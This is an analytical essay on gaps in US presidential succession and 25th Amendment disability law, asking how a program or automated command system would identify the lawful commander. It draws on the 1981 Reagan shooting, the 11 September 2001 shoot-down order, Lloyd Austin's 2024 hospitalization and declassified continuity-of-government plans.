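Brownell (2017), in *What to Do If Simultaneous Presidential and Vice Presidential Inability Struck Today*, proposes that a wider group, made up of the Speaker, the president pro tempore and a Cabinet majority, decide together that both leaders are disabled. Government lawyers would write an opinion explaining the legal basis, the group would announce the Speaker as acting president, and Congress would then be asked to ratify the whole process. Brownell offers this as the least bad option. It is the most likely of the three to win public acceptance, but also the slowest.

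A declaration signed only by the Speaker would therefore transfer command under Feerick's theory but not under the other two. A program could not determine from the statute which theory to apply, because the statute does not address the question.

Leaders have sometimes improvised. In December 1963, with the vice presidency vacant, Lyndon Johnson and Speaker John McCormack signed a letter allowing McCormack to take over if Johnson could not communicate. McCormack described the agreement as "outside the law", and Richard Nixon thought his own earlier agreement with Eisenhower had no legal force. Vice President Dick Cheney, who had survived four heart attacks, wrote a resignation letter in advance and told his counsel to give it to President Bush if Cheney became incapacitated. Bush could then have accepted it and nominated a replacement. A program could process that resignation, but not a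 disability that no document can record. No other vice president is known to have done the same as Cheney.

### Whether the Speaker is an "officer"

Article II lets Congress declare "what Officer shall then act as President" when neither the president nor the vice president can serve. Congress chose the Speaker of the House, followed by the Senate's president pro tempore. In a 1995 article, Akhil and Vikram Amar argued that this choice is unconstitutional because legislative leaders are not officers in the sense Article II requires. On their view, the first lawful successor after the vice president is the secretary of state.

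Critics of the 1947 act also cite other parts of the Constitution. Nobody who holds an office under the United States may sit in Congress, so a sitting Speaker cannot hold one. The president commissions all officers of the United States but doesn't commission the Speaker. The Amars themselves found this textual argument forceful but "not quite a slam dunk", and put more weight on the separation of powers. A Speaker who is next in line gives members of Congress a reason to impeach both the president and the vice president, and the framers did not want Congress to choose the president.

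John Manning, a law professor, replied that the case was not proved. A draft at the Constitutional Convention used the phrase "officer of the United States", but the Convention adopted "Officer", which could be broader. The Constitution also provides for the House to choose "their Speaker and other Officers". Goldstein also cites historical practice. George Washington signed the first succession law, which put the two legislative leaders next after the vice president, and they held those places for 165 of the 228 years up to 2020. The executive branch has repeatedly accepted the arrangement, including in a 1963 Justice Department opinion.

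Goldstein also uses the Amars' structural argument against them. If an election produces neither a president nor a vice president, the 20th Amendment lets Congress name any "person" to act as president. A newly elected Speaker is the obvious choice then, since the only Cabinet belongs to the outgoing president. But the Amars' objections would apply to that choice too, which suggests that the objections are too broad.

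The dispute comes up again whenever people imagine both the president and the vice president leaving office. Brownell (2022) cites the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who considered whether impeaching both would make Nancy Pelosi acting president, but warned that the scholars' doubts about legislative succession were "a catch."

A programmer should write the rule to name the Speaker, since an act of Congress applies until a court strikes it down. The secretary of state could still show a general a published legal argument for a competing claim. Brownell thinks that claim would be very hard to press after decades of official statements to the contrary, which seems right as a prediction. But no court has decided the question, and the first case would probably arise while both claimants were giving orders.

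### Acting secretaries

Whether acting secretaries may sign a Section 4 declaration has been in doubt since 1965. A House report that year and Senator Robert Kennedy indicated that they may, though Bayh once said in debate that they could not take part. The Office of Legal Counsel has said only that they "might be entitled to participate". *Acting Cabinet Secretaries and the Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (Heilpern, 2023) concludes that they count, while *Principal Officers and the Function of Section 4 of the 25th Amendment* (Krishnamurthi and Salib) questions the consensus that they do.

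Some Cabinet secretaries discussed Section 4 after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. According to Heilpern, they worried that the text was unclear about whether to include three acting colleagues.

Suppose three of the 15 secretaries are acting. If acting secretaries count, 15 people can sign and eight must. If they don't, the requirement might still be eight, a majority of the 15 posts, or it might fall to seven, a majority of the 12 confirmed secretaries. A declaration signed by five confirmed and three acting secretaries is valid only if acting secretaries count. One signed by seven confirmed secretaries is valid only if acting secretaries don't count and their posts are left out of the total. In either case, two programmers who read the rule differently would name different commanders, one the vice president and the other the president.

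The line of succession has a similar problem. Its Cabinet part covers "officers appointed, by and with the advice and consent of the Senate". Suppose the president, the vice president, both congressional leaders and the secretary of state are dead, and the State Department is being run by the deputy secretary, whom the Senate confirmed only as deputy. On a strict reading, the list includes only the secretary of state, so with that office vacant the treasury secretary is next. But the deputy could qualify under a literal reading, as a Senate-confirmed officer at the head of the department. The 1886 succession law required the Senate's consent "to the offices therein named", which favored the strict reading, but the 1947 act omits those words.

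### A Speaker who arrives late

Under the 1947 act, a Cabinet member acting as president must give way if a Speaker or president pro tempore later becomes able to serve, but not if a more senior Cabinet member recovers.

The Amars argued that this rule is unconstitutional too. Article II provides that the officer Congress designates shall act "until the Disability be removed, or a President shall be elected". The choice of a new Speaker is neither event. Supporters of the act can reply that Congress may decide which officer acts, and may rank a Speaker above a secretary.

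Suppose an attack kills the president, the vice president and both congressional leaders, and the secretary of state takes charge. A week later the surviving representatives elect a new Speaker, who resigns from the House and takes the oath. A program based on the act would switch to the Speaker at that moment, while one based on the Amars' argument would keep the secretary. The act also gives the House leverage over the secretary until then, because members unhappy with the secretary's conduct of a war could replace the commander in chief by electing a Speaker.

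### A president who dismisses the signers

Presidents can dismiss department heads at will, and Section 4 contains no exception. A president who hears that seven secretaries have signed a declaration can fire some of them before an eighth signs.

After a transfer, the answer depends on who holds power during the four days. If the president's letter restored the powers immediately, Kalt's defiant president could lawfully fire the Cabinet, and no objection would reach Congress. A commentary in the Anchorage Daily News (2020) warned that a deranged president could use such dismissals to escape further challenge. Two members of the House raised this danger in 1965, and it was among the reasons for leaving the vice president in charge. On Kalt's and Goldstein's reading, the president has no power to fire the Cabinet during those days, so the dismissals have no legal effect.

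That reading leaves a less familiar problem. Goldstein notes that an acting president can formally exercise any presidential power, which would include dismissing department heads. A vice president who expected to lose the second Cabinet vote could replace a few doubters with acting secretaries and win, if their votes count. The amendment doesn't forbid this, but the vice president would still have to persuade two-thirds of both houses afterwards.

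Dismissals also create a circular dependency in the program. To work out who has the president's powers, holder(t) uses a roster of department heads, but that roster depends on which dismissals are valid, and only the person with the president's powers can validly dismiss a department head. A programmer can avoid this by processing events in strict order and accepting a dismissal only from whoever held the powers at that minute. This works until holder(t) returns "undetermined" for some minute, after which the program cannot update the roster either.

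### The military line beside the presidential one

In a 1971 directive, the Pentagon used its own term, "national command authorities", for the source of lawful military orders, and defined it as the president and the secretary of defense "or their duly deputized alternates or ...". The phrase stayed in military documents until the Pentagon dropped the term in the early 2000s.

The definition was probably meant to exclude everyone else, especially generals. But it joins two people who have different successors: the vice president for the president, and the deputy secretary of defense for the secretary. If the president is killed, one reader would conclude that the vice president takes the president's place. Another would conclude that the secretary, as the surviving member of the pair, is in charge, which is close to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's claim of command in 1981. The phrase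 "duly deputized alternates" adds a third group, people chosen beforehand by one of the two, but does not identify the law under which they could be chosen.

Something like the second reading still circulates. *Americans Shouldn't Doubt the Nuclear Chain of Command*, a 2024 article in The National Interest, correctly distinguishes the military chain of command from the order of succession. It then asserts that if a president cannot decide whether to use nuclear weapons, authority "cascades down the chain of command" to the defense secretary and the combatant commanders.

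Public law gives this claim little support. The 25th Amendment and the 1947 act transfer all of the president's powers and duties, including command of the armed forces. The defense secretary is sixth in line, counting the vice president. Section 162 of title 10 sets the route that orders follow down from the president, but it does not pass the president's own authority down that route when the president is disabled. Brownell includes military command among the duties that no president can delegate, so that without a president there is no commander in chief. A president might have authorized subordinates beforehand to act in some emergency, but their authority would then come from that order, not from their place in the chain of command.

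The two lines would diverge if a president died while the vice president was on an aircraft with a broken radio. Under Section 1 the vice president becomes president at once, but may be unable to use the powers of the office until taking the oath. A program built on succession law would return the vice president's name and wait for the radio to be repaired, while one built on the National Interest's account would accept a launch order from the defense secretary within a minute.

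### Two commanders at 3:05 in the afternoon

The 2026 Washington Examiner column *Why invoking the 25th Amendment to oust Trump would never work* describes how the Section 4 process might begin in wartime. In its hypothetical, a president orders something catastrophic, and the defense secretary holds the order back and calls the vice president. With a few more details, this scenario could produce two commanders at once.

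Suppose that three of the 15 departments have acting heads, and that a large fleet of armed drones is waiting for orders.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The vice president and eight department heads, three of them acting, send a declaration to Congress by courier. The defense secretary is one of the five confirmed signers |
| 2:10 | The president dismisses the defense secretary and names an acting replacement |
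| 2:40 | The two congressional officers receive the declaration |
| 3:00 | The president sends them a letter denying any inability |
| 3:05 | The president, through the new defense secretary, orders the drones to strike. The vice president, through the old one, orders them to stay on the ground |

The vice president is in command at 3:05 only if three legal questions are all resolved in the vice president's favor. First, acting secretaries must count as signers. Otherwise the declaration has only five valid signatures, which is too few. Second, power must pass when the declaration is sent. If it passes only on arrival, the president could still lawfully dismiss the defense secretary at 2:10, which leaves seven signers in office when the declaration arrives, also too few. (This assumes that signers must still hold office when the declaration takes effect, which is also unsettled.) Third, the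 president's letter must not restore the president's powers immediately.

Three questions with two possible answers each make eight combinations, and the president commands in seven of them. A program that treated every combination as equally likely would launch the strike. But most scholars favor the vice president on all three questions. Suppose a lawyer gives the vice president's side an 85 percent chance of being right on the first question, 90 percent on the second and 95 percent on the third. If the questions are independent, the vice president's overall chance is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 73 percent. The conclusion about who may order a strike is therefore less certain than any of the three answers it depends on.

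The combatant commander who controls the drones would also have trouble telling which orders are valid. Each order would come down a chain of command that looks complete, from a claimant to the presidency through a person claiming to be defense secretary. Checking who is defense secretary wouldn't help, because that depends on who is president.

A cautious holder(t) would return "undetermined" and the drones would hold their position, which is what the vice president ordered. If the two orders had been reversed, the same fallback would have carried out the president's. Doing nothing by default favors whichever claimant wants nothing done, which is easier to defend when the action can't be undone.

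### Which gaps Congress could close

Reformers have worked on these problems for decades. The Heritage Foundation's *Presidential Succession*, by Feerick, names two groups that studied cases such as a missing vice president or two disabled leaders: the Continuity of Government Commission, a private panel that reported on the presidency in 2009, and the presidential succession clinics at Fordham Law School. The groups also considered a Speaker or Cabinet member who falls ill while acting as president, another case for which the law has no procedure.

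| What it would take | Gaps it could close |
|---|---|
| An ordinary statute | Who declares both leaders unable; the Speaker's disputed place in line; the rule that lets a late Speaker take over; acting secretaries in the line of succession |
| A statute under the "other body" clause | Acting secretaries in the Section 4 vote; signers whom the president can dismiss |
| A constitutional amendment, for certainty | Who holds power during the four days; the vice president's veto over Section 4 |
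| A judgment in each case | Whether a president or vice president is unable to serve, or has recovered |

Article II gives Congress express power over cases in which both the president and the vice president are disabled. Amar and Amar thought a simple statute could probably fix the problem of the missing vice president. The second Fordham clinic proposed procedures for declaring the vice president, or both leaders, unable to serve. Feerick, in the Heritage Foundation's *The Presidential Succession Amendment*, still lists as an open question whether Congress could let the next person in line join the Cabinet in declaring both leaders unable to serve. Congress has weaker authority when only the vice president is disabled, since Brownell finds no comparable constitutional provision for that case.

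Removing the legislative leaders from the line would end both the argument over "officers" and the problem of the late Speaker. The Continuity of Government Commission was among the critics who doubted that the Constitution allows those leaders in the line. Goldstein suggests a compromise in which the line would consist of Cabinet members whenever a Speaker's succession would hand the presidency to the other party. Bayh's first draft of the amendment would have restored Cabinet succession, but he dropped the idea because he expected resistance in the House. The second Fordham clinic also judged that only the attorney general and the secretaries of state, defense, treasury and homeland security were well suited to succeed. A shorter list would be easier to keep current, but an attack on Washington could more easily wipe it out, since everyone now in line works there.

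The second row relies on Congress's power to give the Cabinet's role under Section 4 to another body. Neale cites Feerick's account that members debating the amendment thought Congress could use this power to keep the Cabinet but enlarge or shrink it. Congress could therefore re-create the existing group and add one sentence about acting secretaries. It could also choose members whom the president cannot dismiss. Representative Jamie Raskin's bills would have done this by having congressional leaders appoint a commission.

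A statute cannot take constitutional powers from one person and give them to another, so only an amendment could settle beyond dispute who holds power during the four days. Easier measures would still help. Goldstein wants the White House to correct its contingency plans, and wants government lawyers to publish opinions on acting secretaries and on who must agree before a president can return early. An opinion published before any dispute arose would be harder to dismiss as partisan than one written during the four days. It would also give programmers an official answer to put into code, though a court or a later administration could reject it.

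If Congress can't agree on everything, Goldstein would have it start with a way to transfer power when there is no working vice president, even without safeguards against a president who returns too soon. A program could easily apply such a law, because a letter from the president would end the transfer. But if the letter met the formal requirements, the program would return command of the armed forces even to a president who was still delirious.

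## Can the facts be established in time? 1981, 2001 and 2024

Even if lawmakers filled every gap in succession law, a program applying it would still need information on who is conscious, who can answer a telephone, which orders have gone out and who approved them. Three American emergencies left detailed records of how long people took to establish such facts: the shooting of Ronald Reagan in 1981, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's hospital stay in January 2024. The presidency didn't change hands in any of them, but each time there was confusion or doubt at the top of the government about who could give orders to the armed forces.

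### The Situation Room on 30 March 1981

John Hinckley shot Reagan outside a Washington hotel at 2:30 in the afternoon. According to Haig's memoir, the State Department's command center told him five minutes later that the television networks were reporting the president unhurt. James Baker, the White House chief of staff, then told him by telephone that a bullet had hit Reagan in the back and that it looked "quite serious".

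Richard Allen, the national security adviser, gathered the available Cabinet members and aides in the Situation Room, a secure suite in the White House basement. By custom nobody taped discussions there, but Allen put his own recorder on the table in plain view. The Hoover Institution (2001) published his account of the day twenty years later, along with the first excerpts from the tapes.

Vice President George H. W. Bush was in the air over Texas. Haig shouted to him over a bad line to turn around, but the plane had to refuel first. Aides disagreed about the plane's communications equipment until they established that it could receive secure written messages but had no secure voice link, according to *March 30, 1981*, the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's annotated transcript of the first tape. Section 4 of the 25th Amendment can't be invoked without the vice president, but Bush could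 not talk about it in confidence until he landed.

At about 3:30 Edwin Meese, the president's counselor, called from the hospital. He said "the national command authority", the Pentagon's loosely defined term for the source of lawful orders, rested with Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger while Bush was away. Haig's job was to calm other governments. Surgeons began operating on Reagan soon afterwards.

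Weinberger told the group that he was having the chairman of the Joint Chiefs put the Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, on a "standby alert". Haig asked whether that meant raising readiness, and Weinberger said no. Haig began to say that the president could carry on as long as he was conscious, but Allen said the president was no longer conscious.

Fred Fielding, the White House counsel, said he was preparing a letter Reagan could use to transfer his powers to Bush temporarily. David Gergen, a White House aide, asked whether the president was under sedation. Haig replied that Reagan wasn't on the operating table, and Gergen told him that he was. "So the helm is right here," Haig said, meaning his own chair, "constitutionally, until the vice president gets here." Gergen said he understood. Allen writes that the others knew three people came before Haig in the line of succession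 but let the mistake pass, because Haig looked ready for a quarrel and they saw no point in starting one.

Upstairs, a reporter asked the deputy press secretary, Larry Speakes, who was running the government, and Speakes replied that he couldn't answer at that time. Haig hurried to the press room. Soon after four o'clock, with Bush still about two hours away, he told the country that "absolutely no alert measures" were necessary or contemplated. Asked who was making decisions, he said that "constitutionally" the order ran from the president to the vice president to the secretary of state. "I am in control here, in the White House," he said. He added that this would last until Bush returned, and that he would check with Bush if anything came up.

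Haig was wrong about both the order of succession and the alert. Weinberger had already told the Situation Room that forces had moved from a normal to a standby condition. When Haig came back, Weinberger reported that missiles from the nearest Soviet submarine could arrive about two minutes sooner than normal. He had ordered bomber crews on alert duty to move from their quarters to their planes, which would save three and a half to four minutes. Haig protested that he was "not a liar" and had just denied any increase in alert.

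They then argued about whether this changed the Defcon level, which runs from 5, the lowest state of readiness, to 1, the highest. Weinberger didn't think it formally did, and Allen presumed that everything was still within Defcon 5. Someone else pointed out that the strategic forces were always at 4.

Haig asked whether the submarine or the shooting had prompted all this. Weinberger answered that until Bush arrived, "the command authority is what I have". Haig told him, "You'd better read the Constitution," and added that they could reach the vice president any time they wanted. Later on the second tape, someone told Weinberger that he had the command authority but that "he", apparently Haig, had the "succession authority". No law makes that distinction. Another person asked what the Constitution provides "when the right man is not available to make a decision", but the Ronald Reagan Presidential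 Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 2)* contains no answer.

### What a machine would have heard

Suppose a command system had been listening to the Situation Room and the television broadcasts, and noting who was in charge.

| Moment | Who lawfully held command | Who claimed it | What the system would have recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3:30, Meese's call | Reagan, about to undergo surgery | Meese, on Weinberger's behalf | The defense secretary has command until the vice president returns |
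| Soon after 4:00, the press room | Reagan, unconscious | Haig, until Bush's return | The secretary of state is in control and no alert is under way |
| Shortly afterwards, the Situation Room | Reagan, unconscious | Weinberger, with Haig objecting | Two rival accounts of who commands, and an order to the bomber crews |

The second column stays the same because nobody signed a transfer of power. Reagan remained president and commander in chief while under anesthetic. Weinberger had the ordinary powers of a defense secretary, which probably covered a precaution like moving the crews, but no law had given him the president's powers.

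No one signed the papers for a transfer under Section 4 either. There were 13 departments in 1981, so Bush would have needed the support of seven department heads. Allen lists five in the Situation Room that afternoon: the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense and transportation, and the attorney general. On the second tape, someone asks what became of "the letter" and is told that Richard Darman, a presidential aide, will hold onto it, as Baker wished.

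By early evening the group still didn't agree on the basic law. In the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Transcripts of 3/30/81 Recording (Tape 3)*, one speaker insisted that a president "can't shift authority", and another had to explain Sections 3 and 4 from the beginning. Even the second speaker wasn't certain who counted as the Cabinet. Others wanted to avoid "questions of succession and incapacity" because Reagan would probably be able to make decisions the next morning. When the Speaker of the House, who was next in line after Bush, asked for Secret Service protection, someone recommended that they "fuzz it up" and get back to him in the morning.

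A program like holder(t), which reads only signed documents, would have returned Reagan's name all afternoon. That was legally correct, but it wouldn't have helped anyone who needed a decision from him. A machine built to wait for officials to certify a commander would have received no certification.

An AI that interprets the law itself would have caught Haig's mistake about the succession at once, since the 1947 act lists the successors in order. But it would have needed the orders going to the bomber bases to tell that his statement about the alert was false, because that could not be learned from any statute.

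It would also have had trouble identifying the speakers. The library's typed transcripts label most speakers on the second tape, and all of them on the third, as "Voice". One of those voices told Weinberger that he had command authority, and the weight that remark deserved would depend on whether the speaker was a lawyer or a press aide.

Some of the machine's input would have been wrong. Somebody announced that the wounded press secretary, James Brady, had died, and Allen asked for a moment of silent prayer before learning that the report was unconfirmed. Brady survived. A log of Weinberger's statements would also have contained conflicting accounts. He told his colleagues that the bomber crews were moving to their planes, and CBS News' *The Day Reagan Was Shot* describes pilots climbing into their bombers as Haig spoke. But that evening Weinberger told Bush that the 249 crews had moved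 only to their alert rooms. He also told Haig that he had given the order because of the shooting, then told Bush that it was because of the submarines.

Bush landed at 6:30 and reached the White House half an hour later. His arrival in the Situation Room ended the argument, although it gave him no legal power that he had lacked while flying over Texas.

Haig later wrote that he should have said "traditionally" or "administratively" instead of "constitutionally". He had meant only that he was the senior Cabinet officer present. He knew the order of succession well, having been White House chief of staff when Richard Nixon resigned. He also conceded that Weinberger came next after the vice president on defense matters, though he called the question moot because Bush would be back soon.

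This is believable, because Haig had told the reporters that he would check with Bush, which someone trying to seize power would be unlikely to promise. But a system that relied on his literal words would have had no way to determine what he meant. His statement about the alert would also have been false with either of the substitute adverbs.

### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

President George W. Bush was healthy throughout the morning of 11 September 2001, so no succession rule applied. He was in Florida when the attacks began and then aboard Air Force One, where communications were poor. Vice President Dick Cheney, in a shelter under the White House, told the military that it could shoot down hijacked airliners approaching Washington.

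A vice president is not in the chain of command, so Cheney could pass on an order from Bush but couldn't give one of his own. HSToday notes that the surviving records don't make clear whether anyone in that chain made the decision.

In August 2003 a member of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, asked which document, if any, gave the president authority to order a shoot-down. The staff's preliminary answer, in the commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, was that probably no statute did. The memorandum also lists, minute by minute, what different parts of the military recorded on the morning of the attacks. The National Military Command Center is the Pentagon's main command post, and the continental air defense region was responsible for the fighters.

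| Time | Command center's log | Air defense region's chat record |
|---|---|---|
| 10:11 | | The western sector asks which rules of engagement apply |
| 10:12 | The vice president has cleared fighters to "take it out" if they confirm that an aircraft is hijacked | |
| 10:16 | The shelter confirms that he has cleared them to engage any unauthorized aircraft heading for Washington | Peacetime rules still apply |
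| 10:26 | | Peacetime rules still apply while the national command authority works on changes |
| 10:31 | | The vice president has cleared fighters to shoot down aircraft that do not respond |
| 10:34 | Cheney tells Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that he has talked to the president | |
| 10:35 | Cheney repeats the instruction, and Rumsfeld asks who has received it | |

For 19 minutes, the command post had a record of permission to shoot while the region that controlled the fighters still worked under peacetime rules. Twenty-three minutes after the command center first logged the order, Rumsfeld, second in the chain of command, was asking where it had gone. By then the order could not have stopped any of the hijackers. According to Fox News, it didn't reach pilots until the last of the four planes had crashed. Cheney believed for a time that fighters had already shot down some aircraft.

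Nobody can document the telephone call that would show whether Cheney was passing on Bush's decision. Both men told the Commission that they had spoken earlier and that Bush had approved. According to notes of their joint interview, quoted by Good Morning America, Bush gave his approval before 10:00, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, heard Cheney's end of the conversation.

The evidence on the other side is mostly the absence of records that might have been made. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets*, the Commission's staff found no log of the call. Cheney's wife and his chief of staff were both taking notes near him, and neither recorded a call to the president just after he entered the conference room.

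Joshua Bolten, the deputy White House chief of staff, was also there. After "a quiet moment", he suggested that Cheney call Bush to confirm the order. Bolten later said he had heard no earlier discussion of it with the president. Records do show that Cheney then called Bush, according to American RadioWorks' *The Shootdown Order*. Vanity Fair (2004) reports that there is no clear evidence of Bush's approval until after Cheney had issued the order twice, and interprets the Commission's careful wording as deep skepticism about the earlier call.

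The call may have happened despite the missing record, since people who are evacuating a building and watching for another plane don't write everything down. But without that record, any judgment about whether a pilot could lawfully have fired at 10:14 depends on whom one believes.

The Commission's staff also found that the standing rules gave the general in charge of North American air defense some power to declare an aircraft hostile and order an engagement, even in peacetime. The rules seemed to be meant for an attack from abroad, but nothing in them appeared to exclude one from inside the country. The memorandum concludes that authority to shoot may have existed below the president and the defense secretary, depending on how commanders read the situation. If so, a commander could have acted lawfully without Cheney's order, but the order itself would still have needed Bush's approval.

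An automated interceptor built on holder(t) would have identified Bush as president and rejected the vice president's order at 10:12. That would have been correct unless Bush had approved the order before 10:00, in which case it would have contradicted the president's decision. The interceptor would have rejected the order either way, because the only difference between the two cases was a call that nobody had logged.

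Logs can also be misleading. An untimed entry in the air defense command's log records that the vice president had allowed forces to engage threatening aircraft over Washington. The Commission's staff placed it between entries for 9:25 and 9:33 and marked it as an anomaly. A program that dated entries by their order would have put Cheney's permission about forty minutes earlier than the command center did.

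### Who was defense secretary in January 2024?

Lloyd Austin's case concerns the defense secretary, who comes directly below the president in the chain of command. If the secretary dies, resigns or is "otherwise unable" to do the job, the law makes the deputy secretary the acting secretary. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Responsibilities and Actions* (2025) found that hardly anyone involved understood this at the time.

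Austin had cancer surgery under general anesthetic on 22 December 2023. He transferred some of his powers to Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks for 36 hours without telling her why. On the evening of 1 January, he went back to the hospital by ambulance with severe pain from complications. The security officer who called the ambulance said that Austin had asked for no lights or sirens and had told him "we're not notifying anybody". Austin denied this, but the inspector general judged that the evidence favored the officer's account.

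Other staff then made the record vaguer. At 7:42 that evening, an email told a small circle that Austin was on his way to the hospital, using a code word for it. Three minutes later a second email described the trip as an "unscheduled event", and at 8:09 staff recalled the first one.

The transfer of authority itself was quick. At 1:54 the next afternoon, the security officer reported that doctors had moved Austin to intensive care. A military assistant called Austin's physician, who advised transferring authority. Hicks, on leave in Puerto Rico, received a text message at 2:16 and replied two minutes later that she would carry on with her plans unless told otherwise. The transfer took effect at 2:22, 28 minutes after the security officer's report.

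Austin's senior military assistant, General Ronald Clark, said the transfer of Austin's powers to Hicks was less a decision than "a trigger". The staff could no longer get a secure telephone to Austin, so someone else had to hold the powers that might be needed immediately, including his roles in defending American airspace, missile defense and nuclear command. Hicks had the equipment to use them, and her staff could get a response from her within minutes as she walked down a street in San Juan.

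What was slow was telling people.

| Who | When they learned that Austin was in the hospital |
|---|---|
| His security staff and a junior military assistant | The night of 1 January |
| His senior military assistant, his chief of staff and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The afternoon of 2 January |
| Hicks | The afternoon of 4 January |
| The White House | 4 January |
| Congress and the public | 5 January |

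Hicks held the powers for a little over 76 hours, until 7:00 p.m. on 5 January. For more than 47 of them, she didn't know that Austin was in the hospital. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that she didn't realize she was acting secretary either. The Pentagon routinely transferred certain operational powers when a secretary was out of contact, and "no one had really put [it] together" that the whole job transferred by law. Accounts differ on whether the chairman of the Joint Chiefs heard on 2 January about the transfer or only about the hospitalization.

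A presidential memorandum required a telephone call to the White House Situation Room "within several minutes" of a Cabinet member's incapacitation, though it didn't define "incapacitation". Nobody made the call in time. Austin's security officer had heard that someone would tell the White House Medical Unit, and texted a colleague that the White House was "tracking". The colleague learned much later that the unit treats patients and wasn't the White House's reporting channel.

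The Pentagon's communications office emailed a notice of the transfer at 2:38, but its log records an instruction not to send one through the automated message system, which guarantees delivery. An official said this was normal for short transfers. A weapon or command program that took its roster from those automated messages would have listed Austin as defense secretary for all 76 hours.

Authority may have legally passed to Hicks before the recorded time of 2:22. The deputy takes over when the secretary becomes unable to serve, without a signature or notice. Since that morning, Austin had been taking medicines that could affect his thinking. If he was unable to do the job by noon, Hicks was acting secretary from then on without anyone knowing it.

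The same doubt applies to the days after Austin took his powers back, which he did without consulting his doctors. On 6 and 8 January he had procedures under moderate sedation, with advice to avoid anything requiring an unimpaired mind for 24 hours. He didn't transfer his powers or tell Hicks. The inspector general concluded that someone should have considered a transfer, but didn't decide whether Austin was "unable" on those days. Austin remembered ordering a transfer at about 1:25 in the afternoon on 11 February, when he returned to the hospital, but other evidence put the order at about 4:30.

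The Pentagon reviewed its own conduct first, and the Department of Defense's *Unclassified Summary of 30-Day Review* (2024) found no sign of ill intent. It attributed the failures to medical privacy laws, which kept doctors from speaking freely, and to the staff's reluctance to pry. The inspector general was harsher, concluding that the handling had unnecessarily increased the risks to national defense, although no operation had suffered.

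### What better records could fix

Some of these failures happened because nobody in the room had the facts. In 1981 Haig didn't know that Reagan was on the operating table, and in 2001 the command post couldn't tell Cheney whether fighters had brought down an airliner. Equipment helps with this, since a program could check each successor's location and the state of their secure link every minute. Hospitals record when anesthesia begins and ends, and officials could sign a privacy waiver on taking office so that those times reach the people who need them.

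The inspector general wanted the Pentagon to use clear events of this kind, such as an ambulance ride or an emergency room visit, as prompts for aides to report that a secretary might be unable to serve. A sensor could supply that prompt, but it couldn't determine whether the secretary was "unable" under the statute, which moderate sedation doesn't settle. Sensors also couldn't establish other facts, such as whether Hinckley was acting alone. That was Weinberger's main worry, and it took investigators to find out. A live feed of a president's medical state would also be very useful to an enemy, who could wait for the right moment or fake the data.

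False statements by insiders need a different remedy, because a sincere official on television looks reliable. A system could have checked Haig's denial against the orders Weinberger had sent to the bomber bases. It could also have ignored Haig's claim to be in control, because a secretary of state has no power to certify such a claim. In general, it would treat what people say about command only as a reason to check the records.

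This works only as long as insiders can't quietly change the records the way Austin's staff did when they recalled the email. Logs that no single office can edit, with copies at the Pentagon, the White House and Congress, would reveal later changes but not entries that were false when entered.

The hardest cases are transfers that took place, or may have taken place, without an announcement. One remedy is to give a transfer or an order no effect until it is recorded. Congress could provide that a deputy secretary takes over only when a notice reaches the National Military Command Center, and a president could direct that forces act on a relayed order only after hearing the president confirm it on a recorded line. People and automated forces could then use the same recorded time. But if a bomb killed the secretary and cut the lines, the deputy would have no powers until someone got the notice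 through. Confirming an order would also add delay, and the shootdown order on 11 September 2001 came too late even without that step.

A more limited version would leave the law unchanged and send the notice automatically whenever the communications office logs a transfer, so that no one could withhold it. The notice would have named the right person for most of Austin's first week in the hospital. It would not have helped on 6 January, when there was no transfer to log.

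It is fairly clear what is missing in each dispute. A recording or switchboard log of a call before 10:12 in which Bush gave his approval would settle whether Cheney was passing on an order. For Austin's sedation, the medical times exist, but "unable" has not been defined. The Pentagon issued a new directive on transfers of authority in May 2024, but the inspector general found that it still didn't properly define "medically incapacitated". Austin accepted all 20 of the inspector general's recommendations in January 2025.

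Drills could show whether officials can establish the facts in time. The White House had planned a presidential succession exercise but cancelled it because of the 1981 shooting. Samuel Gammon, a State Department official at the time, recalled that the department's emergency manual covered a president's death but not a long incapacity. His oral history was published by ADST, an association that interviews former diplomats.

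A useful drill would come without warning, put a leader out of action in an ambiguous way, and include at least one confident official who is wrong. Observers would measure how long the right name took to reach the command center and count how often a wrong one arrived first. The acceptable delay depends on the automated system. Weinberger moved the bomber crews to save about four minutes, while Austin's staff needed 28 minutes even with a willing deputy and a doctor on the telephone.

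## Can secret continuity plans be reconciled with the public law?

The line of succession is public, but the plans for preserving it through an attack are mostly secret. Declassified papers show that in the late 1970s and 1980s the government planned to hide several possible successors in different places, so that at least one would survive. Reporters have written that under Ronald Reagan, officials also prepared to install a successor out of the legal order, or even someone the law didn't name. Many of the records that could confirm or refute this are still secret.

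A plan that protects only the people listed in the 1947 act doesn't change whom a machine should obey. If a plan allows somebody else to take command, the engineers who program the machine have to choose between the act and a secret order.

### What the declassified papers contain

The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has posted a briefing that the Federal Preparedness Agency drafted for Vice President Walter Mondale in August 1977. The agency planned for the survival of every successor below the vice president. After an enemy missile launch, the president could order an "alpha alert", and helicopters would carry the successors out of Washington. In a June 1977 test, a stand-in for the attorney general was in the air eight minutes after leaving the office. The briefer thought a nuclear blast would have destroyed the helicopter anyway. There were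 also too few helicopters, so some successors would have had to share, partly defeating the purpose of dispersing them.

The planners followed the public law on who could succeed the president. They left the treasury secretary's place in the line vacant because he was born abroad.

On 30 June 1980, President Jimmy Carter signed PD-58, which required that the presidency be able to survive repeated nuclear attacks over a long period, command the armed forces, negotiate with enemies and run the country. The text, with a few lines removed, appears in the State Department Office of the Historian's *Presidential Directive/NSC–58* (1980). Carter set up an office under the defense secretary to build a system that could support at least five successors by 1984 and at least ten by the late 1980s. The public did not learn this for a long time. An archived official list of Carter's directives, *PD List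 2*, still marks PD-58 as either unreviewed or withheld in full.

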